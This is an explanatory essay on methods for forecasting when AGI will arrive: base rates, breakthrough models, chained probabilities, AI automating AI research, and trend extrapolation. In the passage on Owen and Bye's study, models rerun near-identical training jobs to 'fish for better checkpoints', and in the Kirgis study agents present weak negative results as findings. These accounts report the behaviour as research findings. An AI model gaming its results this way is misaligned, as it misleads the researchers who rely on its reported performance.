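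This raises the result only if AI is growing faster than an ordinary field. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he counted 4.3% growth as one trial, equivalent to a year in an ordinary field. He estimated from the number of published papers that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about 2.6 trials. The 64 years to 2020 then contained 164 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 would contain 41 more trials. With *p* at 1/300, the formula gives 8%, about twice the result for calendar years. Starting from the end of 2026 instead, with the same growth rate, it gives about 5%.

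The extra trials count as past failures too, which is why two and a half times as many of them only double the answer.

To define a trial in terms of computation, he had to estimate how much additional computation was equivalent to a given increase in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation required for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated a 1% increase in research as equivalent to a 5% increase in computation. One trial is then a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system.

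By 2020, the computation used in the largest AI training run was nearly 18 powers of ten greater than what one dollar bought in 1956, which counts as about 220 failed trials. Tom Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. That adds between 42 and 80 trials, and the formula then gives a 7.5% to 13% probability of AGI by 2036, close to his own 7% and 13%.

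His central estimate for computation was higher still, at 15%, because he gave weight to comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Under one of these comparisons, the count starts only when a training run first used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. That happened shortly before 2020, so nearly all the past failures are excluded.

### The central estimate of 8%

To combine these versions, Davidson gave calendar years, researcher-years and computation an initial weight of 30% each, and left 10% for the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI. He then reduced each version's weight according to how probable AGI by 2020 had been under it. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, ranging from 1% with pessimistic choices for every input to 18% with optimistic ones.

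The reweighting can leave a forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 with a much lower probability of AGI today. Davidson gave an example in the forum discussion, shown here with figures for the end of 2026. A forecaster starts with 20% on "AGI is impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. Because Laplace's rule made 70 years of failure so unlikely, "impossible" now has a weight of 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 1%. If she replaces Laplace's first-year probability of one half with 1/100, "impossible" rises only to 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.9%.

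The 8% figure is also out of date, since it treats 2021 to 2026 as years in which AGI might still arrive. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. Another year without AGI lowers it to a little over 4%, which is this method's best single estimate for the end of 2036.

His AGI is harder to achieve than the one LEAP's panel will judge, which is allowed to cost five times as much as a person and to fail at a tenth of each job's tasks. LEAP's event should therefore be somewhat more likely. The method can't be used to estimate how much more likely, because its reference classes are too vague to capture the difference, a weakness he acknowledged.

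### Objections to the method

The model treats each year of research like a lottery ticket, even though research is cumulative. It therefore implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, which is clearly wrong. Davidson replied that the results depend far more on the inputs than on this assumption. When he modeled AGI as requiring several steps in sequence, without specifying how many were already complete, the yearly chance started much lower but was within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

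He also answered the complaint that the size of a trial is arbitrary by choosing the trial and its first probability together. An even chance within 299 years is an even chance within 3,588 months, so a monthly trial should start at 1/3589, and the formula then gives the same 2.6% by 2036 as yearly trials. This doesn't settle whether to count years, researchers or computation, and that choice moved his central estimate from 4% to 15%.

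Critics can also object that he picked the reference classes by hand. He answered that several imperfect classes are better than one or none, and that readers should put in their own. This is a fair defence of using the method, but not of any exact figure. Across the range he thought reasonable for the first-trial probability, today's answer varies sixfold, from 0.9% to 5.6%. He also conceded in the forum discussion that he may have chosen low values partly because he knew that AGI had not arrived. If so, he counted the same failures twice, and the results are too low.

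The most serious objection is that the method ignores visible progress in AI. It counts 2026, when AI was solving research problems in mathematics, the same as 1974, as a year without AGI. Davidson intended this because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust using evidence about AI itself, and he never offered 8% as his overall view. He also said that the method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving.

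In 2021 he thought that including the missing evidence would lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Leaving it out now probably makes the figures too low. The base rate is still useful because it shows how much a forecast depends on other evidence. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2036 is claiming that what she knows about AI justifies raising the estimate from about 4%, and she should be able to say what that knowledge is.

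### When a new tool changes the hazard

Mathematical conjectures were the reference class with the best data. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, describes a collection of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts gathered from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when mathematicians posed each conjecture and when, if ever, they resolved it. It then estimated the share still open after any given number of years, using a method that also counts the time unsolved conjectures have spent open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely.

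An exponential curve means that an open conjecture has the same chance of being resolved every year, here about 0.6%. A forecaster in 2020 with a list of 100 notable open conjectures would have expected about six of them to be resolved by 2030.

Bergal warned that the sample could be biased in either direction. Wikipedia may be more likely to mention an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which would make the hazard rate look too high. Hard conjectures may also become more famous than easy ones, which would make it look too low. But even a perfect sample would not have prepared a forecaster for 2026, when AI resolved many open problems.

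Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025 and reports that models later solved over half of First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Much of the early help was modest. According to Scientific American, language models working on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly searched the literature for overlooked answers, and in many other cases they combined existing theorems. In at least two cases, a model found an original proof with little human input.

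The old rate partly reflected how few experts had time for any one problem. A tool that reads everything and can work on every problem at once removes that limit for the whole list, so the forecaster's errors don't average out across the 100 conjectures. If the hazard rises twentyfold, from 0.6% to 12% a year, the chance that a given conjecture is resolved within ten years goes from 6% to 72%. She also can't simply project the new rate, because the tool may quickly solve the problems within its reach and leave the rest unsolved, and the hazard will then drop again.

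The hazard for AGI could change in the same way, for example if AI takes over much of the work of AI research. The obvious way to represent such a change in Davidson's method is to move the start date. A forecaster might argue that large language models began a new era and restart the count at the end of 2022, leaving only four failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 only from 2.6% to 3.2%, because the earlier failures had hardly lowered the estimate.

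To get a much higher figure, the forecaster also has to raise the first-trial probability for the new era. At 1/50 the chance by 2036 is 16%, and at 1/20 it is 30%. She can't use a reference class to choose between these values, because no earlier field had a tool that could do part of its research. She has to judge from the details of AI, including how soon researchers might find the innovations that are still missing.

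## Turning a list of missing breakthroughs into dates

To get a date from a list of missing abilities, a forecaster has to estimate how many breakthroughs those abilities require and how quickly researchers will make them. She will be unsure of both, so she can give each possible number of breakthroughs a probability, estimate the timing for each, and average the results, weighted by those probabilities.

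### The insight model

The Median Group, a research organization, built a model of this kind from the history of AI. The group assumed that AI advances through insights, or discoveries that let a system do more without using more resources. It listed past insights at least as significant as LSTM, a 1997 network design for handling sequences such as speech and text. It then fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945, which assumes that insights arrive at a steady rate.

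To turn the rate into a date, the forecaster must also estimate what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. Users of the model can enter their own distribution for this share or use a Pareto distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance that AGI needs more than *x* times as many insights as researchers have found so far is *x*^−*a*. A smaller exponent *a* makes it more likely that AGI needs a very large number of insights.

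Epoch AI's review of timeline models lists the resulting forecast as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

A simplified version shows why. If insights have arrived steadily since 1945, then after *n* years without AGI the chance that it arrives in the next *m* years is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^*a*. Setting *n* to 72 years and *a* to 0.22 reproduces all three percentages to within one point. Both values are fitted to the table and may differ from the Median Group's own. With that exponent, AGI has a 60% chance of needing more than ten times as many insights as the field found in its first 72 years, and a 36% chance of needing more than a hundred times as many. At a steady rate, finding ten times as many takes about seven centuries.

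The same formula gives 2.5% by the end of 2036 if we start from the end of 2026 instead. Epoch AI notes that a straight line may be too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. But the result depends much less on the rate than on the Pareto distribution. If insights came ten times as fast from now on, the chance by 2036 would be only 16%.

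The model forecasts late dates mainly because it treats the amount of missing knowledge as almost completely unknown. That assumption was defensible without evidence about how far AI had come, but it is hard to defend now because it implies that AI systems able to prove famous conjectures probably rest on less than a tenth of the insights that AGI requires. Epoch AI's staff also had little confidence in the model, giving it 3% of the weight when they averaged five models.

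### A model with an unknown number of breakthroughs

A forecaster who has made a list can use it to replace the Pareto distribution with a narrower one. The simplest way to model the timing is as a Poisson process, in which breakthroughs arrive at random but at a constant average rate. If the rate is *r* per year, the chance of exactly *j* breakthroughs in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*) × (*rt*)^*j* / *j*!

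where *j*! means 1 × 2 × … × *j*, and 0! is 1. If AGI needs *k* breakthroughs in sequence, it arrives within *t* years unless there are fewer than *k* of them, so she adds up the chances of 0, 1, … , *k* − 1 breakthroughs and subtracts the total from 1.

Suppose a forecaster expects breakthroughs to arrive once every five years on average, or two in ten years. The chance of none in ten years is e^−2, or 14%, and the chance of exactly one is 27%. AGI therefore has an 86% chance of arriving within ten years if it needs one breakthrough, and a 59% chance if it needs two. The forecaster doesn't know *k*, the number of breakthroughs needed, so she gives each possible value a weight. The weights and rates below are invented.

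| Breakthroughs still needed | Weight | One per ten years | One per five years | One per two and a half years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 14% | 57% |
| Chance of AGI within ten years | | 47% | 67% | 88% |

The answer of 67% is far above the base rate of about 4%, mostly because the weights give no probability to a long list of missing breakthroughs. At one breakthrough per five years, she would have to be sure that five are missing for her answer to fall to 5%.

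The rate needs some historical support. A forecaster might count the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning systems in 2024, which makes three breakthroughs in fifteen years. She has to use the same standard for the list of missing breakthroughs. If she counts only breakthroughs as large as the transformer when she estimates the rate, but lists every unsolved problem, her date will be much too late. She also has to allow for breakthroughs that are irrelevant to AGI. If half are, useful ones come only once every ten years, and the answer falls to 47%.

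A forecaster may well be unsure of the rate of breakthroughs by a factor of four. If she gives equal weight to one breakthrough per ten years and one per two and a half years, the chance of AGI within ten years is 68%, almost the same as with a fixed rate of one per five years. But the chance that AGI takes more than thirty years rises from 4% to 10%, because the slower rate delays every breakthrough on the list.

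The top row of the table is unrealistic because the model has AGI arriving immediately if no breakthrough is missing. Companies would still need time to turn known methods into a product, and LEAP's panel would need time to agree that it qualified. Adding two years between the last breakthrough and the event lowers the 67% to 60%.

### Parallel work and alternative routes

Researchers can work on several missing breakthroughs at once, unless one builds on another, but this doesn't by itself change the forecast. Suppose four breakthroughs are missing, and the same researchers divide themselves among the four problems, moving to the unsolved ones whenever one is solved. If progress is proportional to effort, the field still produces one breakthrough every five years on average, and the chance of all four within ten years is still 14%.

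Parallel work helps when it brings in more effort. If each of the four problems attracts a community as productive as the whole field was before, each has an 86% chance of being solved within ten years, and the chance that all four are solved is 0.865^4, or 56%. Making the same change for every value of *k* raises the overall probability from 67% to 80%. A forecaster can partly check whether the money and people for this extra effort exist.

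Alternative routes also bring the date forward. Steven Byrnes expects a more brain-like learning algorithm, and he could be right even if the rest of the field is working on the wrong list. Suppose one such discovery would be enough for AGI and would take thirty years on average to arrive. It then has a 28% chance of arriving within ten years. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.33 × 0.72, or 24%, so the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 67% to 76%.

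That is probably too generous, because both routes depend on the same supply of computing power and researchers, and both will be slow if intelligence is harder to build than people think. The more likely they are to fail together, the less the second route raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Multiplying many steps

The problem of shared causes is more serious when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many necessary steps. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They gave each step a probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

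| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself, such as a warning to slow down | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
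| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small result. They wrote that the method could mislead if it ignored parallel paths or used probabilities that didn't really assume success in the earlier steps, and they thought they had avoided both mistakes. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten probabilities have to average about 79%, compared with 58% in the essay.

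A critic of the essay compared its method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer for symmetrical quantities is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can offset a low value for another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would offset disappointing chips. The critic later conceded that the essay allowed for this within the 16% step, but then could not see what the separate 60% and 40% were meant to measure.

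Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, which is a valid calculation. He added that their unconditional probabilities for some steps were far lower, because they expected progress towards AGI to speed up the rest.

If each step's probability assumes success in all the earlier steps, multiplying the probabilities gives the correct chance that every step succeeds, however closely the steps are related. But such probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose there are ten steps, and AI progress as a whole is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has an independent 90% chance of success if progress is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Each step's overall chance is therefore 60%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, because there is a 50% chance that progress is easy, and in that case all ten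 succeed 35% of the time (0.9^10).

To get 17% by multiplication, the forecaster would have to raise her estimate to 75% for the second step and to almost 90% for the tenth. For the tenth, she has to assume that nine difficult steps have already succeeded, and few people raise their estimates enough to reflect that.

Another problem is that the second step has no single probability. Sanders reasonably pointed out in the discussion that the 40% for fast learning depended on when the algorithms arrived. If they came only in 2038, little time would be left to train them on nearly every human task. The chance would be much higher if they came in 2028. A model that works with dates, such as the Poisson model, accounts for this because an early first breakthrough leaves more time for the others.

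The critic also pointed out that AI that had mastered research could help design the robots, so physical work might follow quickly even if it looks very hard today. LEAP's definition of AGI has no robot step and a looser cost limit, so the 0.4% estimate doesn't apply to it.

A long list can help forecasters notice an obstacle they had forgotten, such as a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But adding necessary steps will lower the estimated probability almost regardless of the evidence, and adding alternative routes will raise it.

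### Whether AI can make the missing inventions

All the calculations so far use the rate of breakthroughs from a time when only people made them. If AI can make breakthroughs too, the rate could rise a great deal.

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought the engineering in their work would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The evidence from 2026 supports this view.

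Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would any submission.

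The agents did all the engineering without help, yet both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors took, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design.

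Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written text. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested more directly, for Epoch AI, whether models can invent. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to devise a new method for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

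Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method also slowed training considerably, and Sol seems to have adapted it from existing techniques. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that lucky results would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

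Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its results, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human method was chosen after it had succeeded. Most human teams with the same budget would probably not have found anything as good either. A fairer test would give the same task to several groups of researchers and count how often they matched the human method. Owen and Bye also say that AI has improved exceptionally fast at this kind of work, so results for mid-2026 models may not hold for long.

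AI does much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases where agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, including the speed of training a small language model. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up such training, has accepted four recent improvements made with AI help. But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits people with deeper contributions, such as Muon, a training method that cut the training time by 21% in 2024.

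This difference suggests that AI might first supply the missing breakthroughs that have a reliable and fairly quick test. If someone devised such a test for continual learning, agents could try thousands of methods against it. Without one, they would have to judge for themselves whether a line of research was worth pursuing, the task on which the agents in Kirgis's study did worst.

### What AI's help does to the rate

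Evidence from inside the companies is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report also states that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, lab chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

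These statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps people design, train and debug its successors. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project still takes 55% as long as before, and the saving is smaller if people must check the code or wait for experiments to finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such savings. People optimizing a training script with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model.

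Kavukcuoglu was also speaking as the head of a company that sells AI, and he gave no measurement that contradicts the October report. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a similar disagreement among observers about whether AI's growing use in research is a step towards full automation or a mundane extension of existing software tools.

In the invented example, a forecaster who thinks AI's help with engineering will raise the rate of breakthroughs by 30% from now on would raise her chance of AGI within ten years from 67% to 75%. If she also expects AI to learn to invent, she has to say when. In a Poisson model with a changing rate, only the expected total number of breakthroughs over the ten years matters. If the rate doubles immediately, she expects four breakthroughs, and the chance of AGI is 88%. If it doubles after five years, she expects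 three, and the chance is 80%.

The 2026 tests support the smaller increase for now, because they show large gains in engineering and very little invention. They are weaker evidence about 2031. Models improved quickly at other tasks during 2026, so it would be a mistake to keep the rate fixed for the whole decade. To estimate when it will change, a forecaster has to look at how fast AI's abilities are growing.

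## Extrapolating trends that already contain past inventions

A forecaster who measures how fast AI is improving doesn't have to list the missing inventions. If a quantity has grown steadily for decades, and much of the growth came from inventions that nobody foresaw, the trend already includes their effects. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that new inventions will keep arriving about as often and help about as much. That assumption is weaker than a claim about what the inventions will be, but it can still be false.

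### Envelope curves

A single technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit, which gives an S-shaped curve. Another technology often then takes over. Forecasters call the line along the tops of the successive S-curves an envelope curve, and it can keep rising long after any one technology has levelled off.

Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, defended forecasting by envelope curves in the late 1960s. In *Turning point* (2006), he summarized his reasoning about economic growth, which was that an economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) explains why the individual curves flatten. A breakthrough makes new improvements possible. Researchers make the easy ones first, and each further gain costs more until they reach a barrier. Someone eventually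 overcomes the barrier, often with an invention from another field.

Electronics followed this pattern. Around 1940, Bell Telephone Laboratories worried that its mechanical switches would use enormous amounts of power by the 1960s. A search mostly by three people led to working transistors by 1948. Integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, followed in 1958 and 1959. They made computers far more reliable than vacuum tubes had. In 1950, people were only beginning to recognise that unreliability was a problem. Gordon Moore of Intel later predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Someone could extend that trend without knowing how engineers would make the transistors smaller.

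However, each new invention may cost more to develop than the last. Ayres gives figures for the processes refineries used to turn heavy oil into petrol. The first, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Its successors in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved performance by 22%, 35% and 25%. The gains stayed about the same size while development costs rose more than a hundredfold, which a forecaster who saw only the performance figures would have missed.

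### Where the accelerator line broke

Particle accelerators had one of the longest envelope curves in technology. The physicist Stanley Livingston plotted each new machine's energy against the year it started, and the record-holders lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, according to *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* by the physics blogger beamjockey (2009). In *High Energy Colliders* (1997), Palmer and Gallardo put the growth at about 33-fold per decade over six decades. They expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then due in 2005, to continue the line almost exactly.

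The line did not continue. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, found that the energy of the collisions themselves grew tenfold per decade until the early 1990s and more slowly after that. The Tevatron had reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) by 1988. If energy had kept growing tenfold per decade from there, colliders would have reached 14 TeV in 1997 and more than 11,000 TeV by 2026. The LHC, designed for 14 TeV, started up more than a decade after 1997, and nobody has built a more powerful collider since.

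Palmer and Gallardo still saw an intact trend in 1997 partly because they used a different measure. They plotted the energy that a beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary target, which rises with the square of the collision energy. Their 33-fold growth per decade is therefore less than sixfold in collision energy, the measure Shiltsev used. A forecaster can choose either measure, and the choice affects when she notices a break in the trend.

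Money was the main limit. Palmer and Gallardo estimated that energy had risen a trillionfold, with a factor of a million coming from new ideas and another million from spending, as the cost of a machine rose from a few thousand dollars to a few billion. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) lists several abandoned projects, including the Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States cancelled in 1993. Shiltsev estimated that the world spends about $3 billion a year on particle physics and could afford at most about $10 billion for its next large machine.

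Even so, invention continued. According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), the construction cost per unit of collision energy fell 200-fold between a machine that opened in 1959 and the LHC. That is about threefold per decade, so on a fixed budget collision energy could have grown at about that rate rather than tenfold per decade. A forecaster in 1990 could have predicted a slowdown from the budgets alone, without knowing future accelerator designs.

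### How wide the forecast should be

Even if the inputs keep growing, progress is uneven, so a forecast should include an estimate of how far the quantity might deviate from the trend line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to calculate this and tested it on dozens of technologies. They studied costs, but the same mathematics applies to rising measures of performance.

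They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the forecaster expects progress at the normal rate from the new level. Fitting a fixed line to the data would instead imply that the technology will soon catch up with the line.

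To forecast *τ* years ahead, she takes the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extends it from the latest value. Her forecast can be wrong because of the future shocks, whose variance adds up to *K*²*τ*. It can also be wrong because she has misjudged the drift. An average of *m* yearly changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and projecting it over *τ* years multiplies that by *τ*². The total variance of the forecast is therefore about

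*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

Suppose some measure of AI performance has doubled every year for ten years, *K* is 0.5, and the forecaster looks five years ahead. The central forecast is a 32-fold gain. The variance is 0.25 × (5 + 2.5), or 1.875, which gives a standard deviation of 1.37. The 90% range of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. Here that is 2.25 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 9.5, so the range runs from about 3-fold to 300-fold.

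Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic. Their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.55 for something that doubles every year, so a *K* of 0.5 is not unusually large for a technology improving that fast.

The table below shows how the 90% range depends on the length of the record, again with *K* = 0.5.

| Years of data | Range five years ahead | Range ten years ahead |
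|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 times either way | 90 times either way |
| 10 | 9.5 times either way | 40 times either way |
| 20 | 8 times either way | 24 times either way |

When the forecast horizon is as long as the record, the two sources of error are equally large. At longer horizons, the error from misjudging the drift is larger. With ten years of data, a forecast from the end of 2026 to the end of 2036 gives a central gain of 1,024-fold and a 90% range from about 26-fold to 40,000-fold.

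### How the method did on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes.

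The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although this bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

These results call for a wider range in the worked example. Allowing for linked shocks and for estimating *K* from the same ten years of data widens the range from a factor of 9.5 either way to a factor of roughly 26. The measure might then barely improve in five years, or it might improve 800-fold.

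The method gives tighter forecasts for technologies that improve slowly and have long records. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year, with a *K* of 0.15 over 33 years. Farmer and Lafond gave only a 5% chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The hindcasts probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies to drop, and the 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

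Forecasters can also extrapolate from production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several alternatives on nearly the same technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the summary of their results quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and showed that the two laws mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

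The near-tie makes sense, because both laws give the same forecast if total production grows by a steady percentage each year. They differ only when that growth rate changes, so data from periods of steady growth can't show whether time or effort drives progress. For accelerators, spending mattered a great deal, and a forecaster who extended the line by date alone went wrong when spending stopped growing.

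### How often trends jump

Progress can also jump above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, the group that collected the mathematical conjectures, searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress on some measure, and another five that delivered between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps in all.

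The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A second cable, in 1866, produced a further jump of 1,335 years. Extrapolating from past progress in the speed of ships would not have predicted either jump.

These counts do not give a base rate. AI Impacts warns that it did not choose the trends at random. According to the original research proposal, quoted in *Discontinuous Progress*, some candidates were technologies that others had already called discontinuous. One trend can also contain several jumps, as the transatlantic messages show. Large jumps are therefore probably rarer than ten in 37 trends suggests.

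Important inventions often caused no jump in the trend. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in the trend of US syphilis deaths. Particle accelerators went through many new designs, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no jump of more than ten years in any measure of their energy, and the trend still slowed down.

Farmer and Lafond studied costs and found little evidence that extreme forecast errors were more common than under a normal distribution. Costs may be less prone to jumps than performance records, since one new machine can set a record but an industry usually needs years to make a new product cheap. The price of a given AI ability is therefore probably easier to extrapolate than the best score on a test.

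### Whether progress in AI algorithms is smooth

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters often treat such gains as smooth exponential growth, driven by a steady supply of new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had produced the gain in training efficiency. They took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most swaps changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times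 that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

Varying the scale revealed the rest of the gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at an easy target score to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements added a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the new rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

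Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the yearly efficiency gains mostly to many small changes. The disagreement is hard to settle. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated a very long way, so a small error in the LSTM's measured growth rate would change the figure of 352 considerably. They also could not explain a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate, which might come from better data or many small ideas. Their study stops in 2023, but they cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, which would be another large step.

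If they are right, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. In their example, a series of ever larger models all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two because the design doesn't change. The apparent growth comes from using more computation with the transformer, an idea from 2017.

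The trend therefore rests on fewer inventions than its many data points suggest. Suppose a forecaster treats the period as containing two large steps that arrived at random, as in the Poisson model. The 90% confidence interval for the expected number of steps in such a period runs from about 0.4 to 6.3, so she knows very little about how soon the next one will come. This may not matter in the short run, since the existing steps keep producing gains while computing budgets grow. It would matter a great deal if budgets stopped growing, because measured algorithmic progress would slow at the same time.

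The same dependence affects forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the usual model multiplies algorithmic quality by training computation, so a jump in algorithmic quality immediately produces an equal jump in ability. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computation to exploit them. Under that model, even if automated researchers suddenly produced many good ideas, the effect would be limited until companies had built more computing capacity.

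### Checks before trusting a trend

The length of the record is the easiest thing to check. A forecast that extends further into the future than the data extend into the past depends mainly on a guess about the drift. Many AI trends, including the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, have less than ten years of data, so projecting them to the end of 2036 exceeds this limit. The forecaster should also count the large inventions within the record, since a hundred data points that all reflect the transformer are weak evidence about what will follow it.

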